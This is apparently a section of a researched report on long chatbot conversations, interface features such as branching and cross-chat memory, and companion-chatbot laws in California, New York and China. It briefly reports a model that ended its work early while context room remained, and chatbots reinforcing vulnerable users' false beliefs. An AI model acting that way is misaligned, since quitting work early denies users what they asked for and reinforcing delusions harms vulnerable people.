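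### A loop between history and attachment

A growing thread may also strengthen the feeling that kept the user there. The more a woman tells her chatbot about her divorce, the more of it the replies can mention. The replies sound more personal, she feels more strongly that somebody knows her, and she writes more, which gives the model more to mention. In *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány et al. propose a more harmful loop, in which a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and a vulnerable person's biases reinforce each other over extended conversations, strengthening false beliefs, deepening the apparent relationship and isolating the person further. They support the part about beliefs with computer simulations, which show that such a loop could work but not that it occurs in real users.

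The evidence for the steps in the milder loop is uneven:

| Step | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|
| A longer history makes replies more personal | The model does receive more personal material, but there seem to be no measurements of how much this changes replies in ordinary chats |
| More personal replies strengthen the impression of a partner | Only in interviews, such as those with users of the companion Day, whose reactions were mixed |
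| The impression of a partner makes people write more | In part. Warmer instructions increased the number of turns at Agnes AI, but the trial didn't measure how users saw the chatbot |
| People write the extra messages in the same thread | Not where they could choose between threads |

The study of 19 users who described psychological harm found that romance and long threads occurred together, as we would expect from the loop, but it couldn't show which came first.

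Even if every step in the loop were real, messages wouldn't have to keep increasing. Suppose an extra 100 messages in one week make the chatbot personal enough to prompt 20 more the next week. Those 20 lead to another 4, and those 4 to about one, so the total levels off at about 125 extra messages. For the increase to continue indefinitely, each extra 100 messages would have to prompt at least another 100. Nobody has estimated how many they actually prompt, and the number probably differs greatly between a lonely person with a companion app and someone planning meals.

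Other effects of length weaken the loop. A chatbot can seem fake when it keeps returning to the same topics, as some of Day's users found, and compaction may remove the details that made it seem close.

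## Designs, reminders and laws that interrupt long threads, and the case against them

Companies and lawmakers have several ways to weaken a loop in which a growing chat history strengthens attachment. They can let people split or edit a thread, carry memories into new ones, make the chatbot sound less like a person, or interrupt the user. Researchers have tested few of these measures, and some of them make a long thread easier to keep.

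### Branches and maps

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users branch a conversation. The user picks a message, and the app opens a new thread that contains everything up to that point. The old thread stays as it was. The woman with the cake recipe could branch after the lemon sponge and try an egg-free version without having to explain Maya's allergy again.

Branching makes thread length harder to measure. Suppose a user branches a 60-message thread after the 40th message and adds ten messages to the new branch. The two threads now hold 110 messages, 40 of them copies. The larger thread holds 55 per cent of the messages (60 / 110) if a researcher counts every stored message, but 86 per cent (60 / 70) if the researcher leaves out the copies.

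There seem to be no published figures on how branching changed the habits of ChatGPT users. The best evidence comes from Amin and colleagues, who built CanvasConvo, the map-based interface that one participant ignored out of habit. It shows the same conversation as an ordinary chat and as a map, where each message is a box and each branch has its own area. Twenty-four people used it for five days.

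The participants created 79 branches, about three each, but did more in the chat (47.2 per cent of recorded actions) than on the map (28.3 per cent). Nearly all found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation. The participant who usually worked in "one long thread" planned an event with one branch for materials and another for the guest list and logistics, and later resumed an idea where they had left it. Another was unsure "what the branch knows and what it doesn't know". A user who misjudges this might repeat information the model already has, or expect it to have information they typed in a different branch.

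These figures are weak evidence that branching changes habits. A required first task encouraged everyone to create several branches, and nobody used an ordinary chat for comparison. Participants opened branches 93 times, only slightly more often than they created them, and the logs don't show whether someone was returning the next day or looking at a new branch for the first time.

One participant also wanted to merge two branches. In *ChatGraPhT*, Kimm and Tan (2025) describe a conversation map that allows this by letting a user write one prompt that follows on from replies in several branches. However, they tested it only on themselves.

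### Editing the old thread

A branch leaves any mistakes in the original thread. Barry and Hines built a chatbot with an "Edit History" mode that removes them. If a user asks about Ireland's economy and then types that they meant Iceland, the model rewrites the whole conversation, including its own replies, as if the user had asked about Iceland.

Seventeen people, mostly technology professionals, completed three scripted tasks with and without this mode. With editing, they rated the thread as cleaner and clearer, found corrections easier, and were more confident that the chatbot would follow them. They were also less inclined to start a new conversation. All five differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), though the tests treated each person's three tasks as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

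The study measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Restarting was also uncommon. Only four of the 17 normally opened a new chat to correct a mistake, while 16 sent a follow-up message.

If the result holds in everyday use, editing will lengthen threads, because it reduces the expected harm from stale context (*H* in the rule for staying or leaving). The programmer with the failed approach had an *H* of 10 minutes and needed five minutes to move to a new thread, so staying would be better if editing removed more than half of the expected harm.

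Some participants complained that rewriting removed useful information, and wanted a version history or a way to compare the old and new text. Rewriting is also a safety risk, because it could delete a remark about suicide that the model would need to answer a later message properly.

### Memory that crosses threads

Cross-chat memory makes it easier to start a new thread, but there seem to be no published figures on thread reuse before and after a company introduced it. Even good figures could mislead, because memory might shorten threads while increasing total use. Suppose Ana kept all 400 of her messages in one thread. With memory, she starts a new thread for each of her 40 sessions, and she sends 500 messages because the chatbot now seems to know her in every thread. Her largest thread's share of her messages falls from 100 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, but she sends 25 per cent more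 messages.

Memory features may also fail to replace what people valued in a thread. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that these features preserve a model of the user but lose the working environment built up in a long conversation. Someone who has spent a month on a mathematical proof needs a record of her failed attempts and why they failed much more than a note that she is interested in geometry.

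### Plainer chatbots and the word "I"

Makers can also reduce a chatbot's human-like cues. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour now include discouraging language and patterns of interaction that could contribute to emotional reliance. Critics such as Ben Shneiderman want to go further and stop chatbots from referring to themselves as "I".

A New York bill to protect minors originally listed "I", "my" and "me" among the chatbot features it would ban, according to an early text from the New York State Senate. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 does not ban pronouns. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the banned features include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has emotions, claims of a personal relationship, flattery, personal opinions, and unprompted questions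 about the user's feelings.

Dropping the pronoun ban was probably sensible. In the InVivoGPT histories, about 31 per cent of ChatGPT's messages contained "I" or similar words, so a ban would have changed a lot of ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested whether a ban would change how people see a chatbot or use its threads.

The trials at Agnes AI and by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI provide better evidence about whole personas. People used the businesslike persona and the neutral voice less than the warmer versions. But among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use than text was, so a plainer chatbot may shorten conversations without protecting the people who use it most.

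It may also be hard to write a law that affects only companion chatbots. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and accessibility tools. The signed law exempts customer service, research and technical assistance bots only if they cannot respond on other topics. A tutor that also chats about football seems to fall under the law, though no court has interpreted it yet.

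### Reminders, advice and limits

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions. Bye and Kuhlmann describe several other pressures to end long conversations. Providers advise people to start a new chat when the old one becomes long or slow, and long threads use up more of a user's allowance. Engineers have also recorded a model that could detect how full its context window was and ended its work early, even though plenty of room was left.

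These measures affect people differently. A reminder takes one click to dismiss and leaves the thread intact. If a provider measures the allowance by the amount of text processed, each message uses more of it in a long thread, which gives Ana a reason to start a new one but not Ben. A cap on the number of messages affects them both equally. A maximum thread length forces people to start a new thread, but some of the users who hit ChatGPT's limit continued with the same companion in the next one.

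No published trial seems to show whether break reminders make people stop, come back later or just dismiss the message. A company could find out by showing the reminders to a random half of the people who qualify for one, then comparing how long each group kept chatting and how much they used the chatbot over the following week. It should not expect the reminders to reduce thread reuse, because someone who takes a walk and returns to the same thread has done what the reminder suggested.

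### California: a break every three hours for minors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, most bots inside video games, and simple voice-activated speakers. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it, it may well include ChatGPT.

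If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law firm ZwillGen reads this as three hours of continuous use. Adults get no timed reminder. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human.

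The three-hour interval may change, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), signed on 10 September 2026, amends the section that contains it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law will impose time limits on minors and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

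### New York: a notice for everyone, and a limit on old information

New York's first law on the subject requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It doesn't have to suggest a break. Unlike California's reminder, New York's notice applies to users of all ages (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

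The law that Hochul signed in October covers minors and anyone whose age the operator has not checked. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), although a news report cited in *Bot Mutiny* gave 1 June. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The text published by the New York State Senate prohibits a chatbot from using information about the user's health, or "matters personal to the user", if the user provided it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The list of banned features includes no timed reminder, but this restriction affects threads more directly than a reminder could.

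Read literally, this applies to old threads as well as cross-chat memory. Suppose a 16-year-old mentions her nut allergy on Monday and returns to the same thread on Wednesday to ask about marzipan. The chatbot would have to answer as if it had never received the first message, although she can still see it on her screen. She would have to explain everything again, and the chatbot could no longer seem to remember her, so she would lose two of the main reasons for returning to an old thread.

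She would also lose a warning that could keep her safe. The same wording might prevent ChatGPT from using its notes about earlier signs of suicidal thoughts when it talks with teenagers. The attorney general or the courts may interpret the ban more narrowly, but as written, a rule against the appearance of a lasting relationship can also remove useful memory.

### China: from a two-hour pop-up to intervention based on risk

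China's rules apply to services that provide sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality and way of communicating. According to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025), the December 2025 draft would have required providers to show a pop-up after more than two hours of continuous use. When people first used a service, logged back in, or showed signs of excessive reliance, providers would also have had to remind them that the content came from AI.

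The final Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to an overview by Yuan and colleagues, the Measures ban inducing emotional dependence, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require intervention in response to risk. The overview does not mention the draft's two-hour interval, so that figure is not safe to cite as current law.

The Measures also set requirements for copying data, giving notice before a service ends and providing a channel for appeals. These can help people keep a conversation's history. Several providers nevertheless closed companion services. Yuan and colleagues caution that the rules did not prescribe a single way to withdraw a service, and that their study does not show that the rules caused any particular closure.

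| Rule | Whom it protects | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Known minors who use companion chatbots | Every three hours of continuing interaction |
| California, 2026 | Minors | Time limits, threats of self-harm |
| New York, 2025 | All users of AI companions | Start of an interaction, then every three hours |
| New York, 2026 | Minors and users whose age the operator hasn't checked | Use of a banned feature, including personal information more than 12 hours old |
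| China, draft of 2025 | Users of human-like services | Two hours of continuous use, first use, new login, signs of over-reliance |
| China, final rules of 2026 | Users of services for sustained emotional interaction | Signs of risk |

### What a three-hour clock misses

None of these reminders depends on the length of a thread. Ana could continue one conversation for ten years in 20-minute sessions and never reach the three-hour mark. Someone who talked to a companion for four hours but opened a new thread every half hour might still get a reminder.

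The result also depends on what counts as one interaction. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's 2025 law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins. Suppose a teenager chats for two hours and 50 minutes, has dinner for 40 minutes, and then chats for another two hours and 50 minutes. If a 30-minute pause ends an interaction, neither chat is long enough to require a three-hour notice. If it takes a one-hour pause, the whole evening is one interaction of six hours and 20 minutes, and the operator owes two notices.

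Most people will rarely see such a notice. At Agnes AI, the average user spent less than 18 minutes with the chatbot over 18 days. Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours with ChatGPT in about three weeks, could have received up to 100 notices under a three-hour rule. The notices would have disclosed that ChatGPT was a machine, but his mistake was believing its answers about his mathematical formula. A suggestion to take a break might have helped him more than another disclosure, though nobody has tested that either.

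### The case for leaving people alone

Bye and Kuhlmann object that, in many of these measures, companies, regulators and clinicians assume that a person who has a long, personal conversation with a chatbot is confused, and then correct them. They think that adults are normally entitled to interpret their own experience, and that an institution that wants to overrule them should have to justify it.

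Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish authority from power. To have authority over how people understand their conversations, an institution would need to take users' accounts seriously, show that it has good enough grounds to override them, and remain open to correction. A company has the power to close a thread or withdraw a model without doing any of this. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 people. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that many of those who protested were describing a real loss, but others treated the protests as proof of unhealthy dependence, so users who disputed that diagnosis seemed to confirm it.

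The argument matters most for neurodivergent people, including autistic people and people with ADHD. Talking to other people can require them to watch faces, guess at implied meanings and hide their natural behaviour, which is tiring. A chatbot requires none of this. It doesn't get impatient when someone repeatedly returns to the same subject, and the user decides when the conversation ends. Bye and Kuhlmann cite studies in which such users say a chatbot suits the way they think, and argue that many of them are well aware that it is a chatbot.

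An autistic student might use one thread to work through her thesis every evening because she thinks best by going back over the same material. After months, the thread would contain many half-formed arguments. A pop-up would break her concentration, and a length limit would force her to rebuild the conversation from a summary that leaves out the arguments she hadn't finished. A product decision that the company considers minor could take away one of the few settings in which she can think easily.

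Bye and Kuhlmann also accuse companies of inconsistency for designing products to bring people back and then treating those who come back as unwell. They point out that long context windows exist mainly for work such as processing large amounts of computer code, while people who want a long conversation get higher costs and advice to start a new one. Companion apps do support long relationships, but often to make money from attachment, so a person who wants continuity without being manipulated has few options.

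They also argue that the evidence is circular. If companies make long conversations difficult and other people make them embarrassing, fewer people will have them or admit to having them. Researchers will then find few such conversations and conclude that hardly anybody needs them.

Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some chatbot users have suffered exploitation, dependence and worsening delusions, and they support crisis care and safeguards against clearly documented harms. But they object that institutions count the harm of people seeing too much in a chatbot and ignore the harm of wrongly telling people they are doing so.

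### How well the objection holds up

The evidence supports Bye and Kuhlmann's claim that people can treat a chatbot socially without being confused about what it is. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and still wanted privacy with it, and Nass's participants were polite to computers they knew were machines. This weakens the case for notices that a chatbot is not human, since many users already know that. But people who know that a companion is software can still be harmed, for example by skipping classes to talk to it or developing a delusion after following its advice.

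Their description of the laws is only partly fair. They argue that California's and New York's 2025 laws both treat personal engagement with chatbots as a sign of illness. But California's timed reminder applies only to minors, and adults receive a notice only when they could reasonably be misled. New York's law fits the criticism better, because every user receives its notice whether or not they seem confused.

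New York's 2026 law fits it even better, although it came after the paper. Under the law, an adult who declines an age check gets a chatbot that may not use personal information from the day before. The operator must offer at least one age-check method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, which reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. If the autistic student declined the check, she would have to tell her chatbot every evening that she is easily overwhelmed and needs its answers in small steps.

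Advice to start a new chat is a weaker example of disrespect for users, because providers have reasons for it that don't depend on anyone's feelings. Long threads cost more to process and can preserve old mistakes. Willison gives programmers the same advice. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that technical limits matter, but their argument is stronger against measures meant to correct the user than against those that save money or improve answers. Even with the latter, a company could explain the trade-off and let the user decide.

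The claim that the evidence is circular is partly true, because people who fear ridicule may not volunteer for studies and length limits do break up some conversations. But most threads stop long before they reach any limit. The undergraduates whose ChatGPT histories ended in January 2024, well before break reminders were introduced, averaged about 6.5 messages per chat. Discouragement can't explain why most people have short conversations, though it could lead studies to undercount the few who want very long ones.

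Neither side has good evidence about how many people are affected. Bye and Kuhlmann make a theoretical argument and rely on other researchers' studies of neurodivergent users' experiences, so the number who lose something important when a thread closes is unknown. The most detailed records of harm come from 19 people selected because they had been harmed. The four-week trial linked heavier use to loneliness but couldn't show that the chatbot caused it.

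### Weighing a cheap interruption against an expensive one

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the type of interruption matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people have very long conversations, ten of them are heading for serious harm, and an interruption would save one of those ten.

If the interruption is a pop-up that takes five seconds to dismiss, the whole group loses about 83 minutes. Almost anyone would accept that to save one person from a breakdown. If it closes the thread and people need an average of three hours to rebuild what they had, the group loses 3,000 hours, or 125 days. That might still be worth it to prevent a death, but it is no longer obvious. The loss would also be uneven, since 50 people who depend on their threads might lose most of those hours while most people lose very little.

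The trade-off depends on the pop-up saving one person. If it helps nobody, even 83 minutes is wasted, and closing a thread could do harm if it drives someone in crisis to start again with a chatbot that has no record of the warning signs. Companies and regulators need to measure whether an interruption works before they can claim that its benefits outweigh the time lost and any harm. Bye and Kuhlmann propose long-term studies comparing people whose chatbots offer high and low continuity, which would help measure both the benefits and the harms.

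Their other proposals would give users more say. Companies would publish changes to memory, context handling and model availability, and the evidence for them. Users could choose what a chatbot keeps between sessions and how a conversation ends. They could also challenge a restriction and receive reasons instead of a restatement of the policy. The autistic student could then turn off break reminders during thesis work, and someone worried about their own habits could set a stricter limit than the default.

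A company could also interrupt only when there are signs of trouble. OpenAI's own tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a system that acted on such flags might have reached him early without disturbing the student. But the company would have to judge from private conversations who is in trouble, and it would sometimes mistake an unusual way of thinking for a delusion. The people most likely to suffer from such mistakes are the ones Bye and Kuhlmann want to protect, so users would need a quick way to contest the system's decisions.
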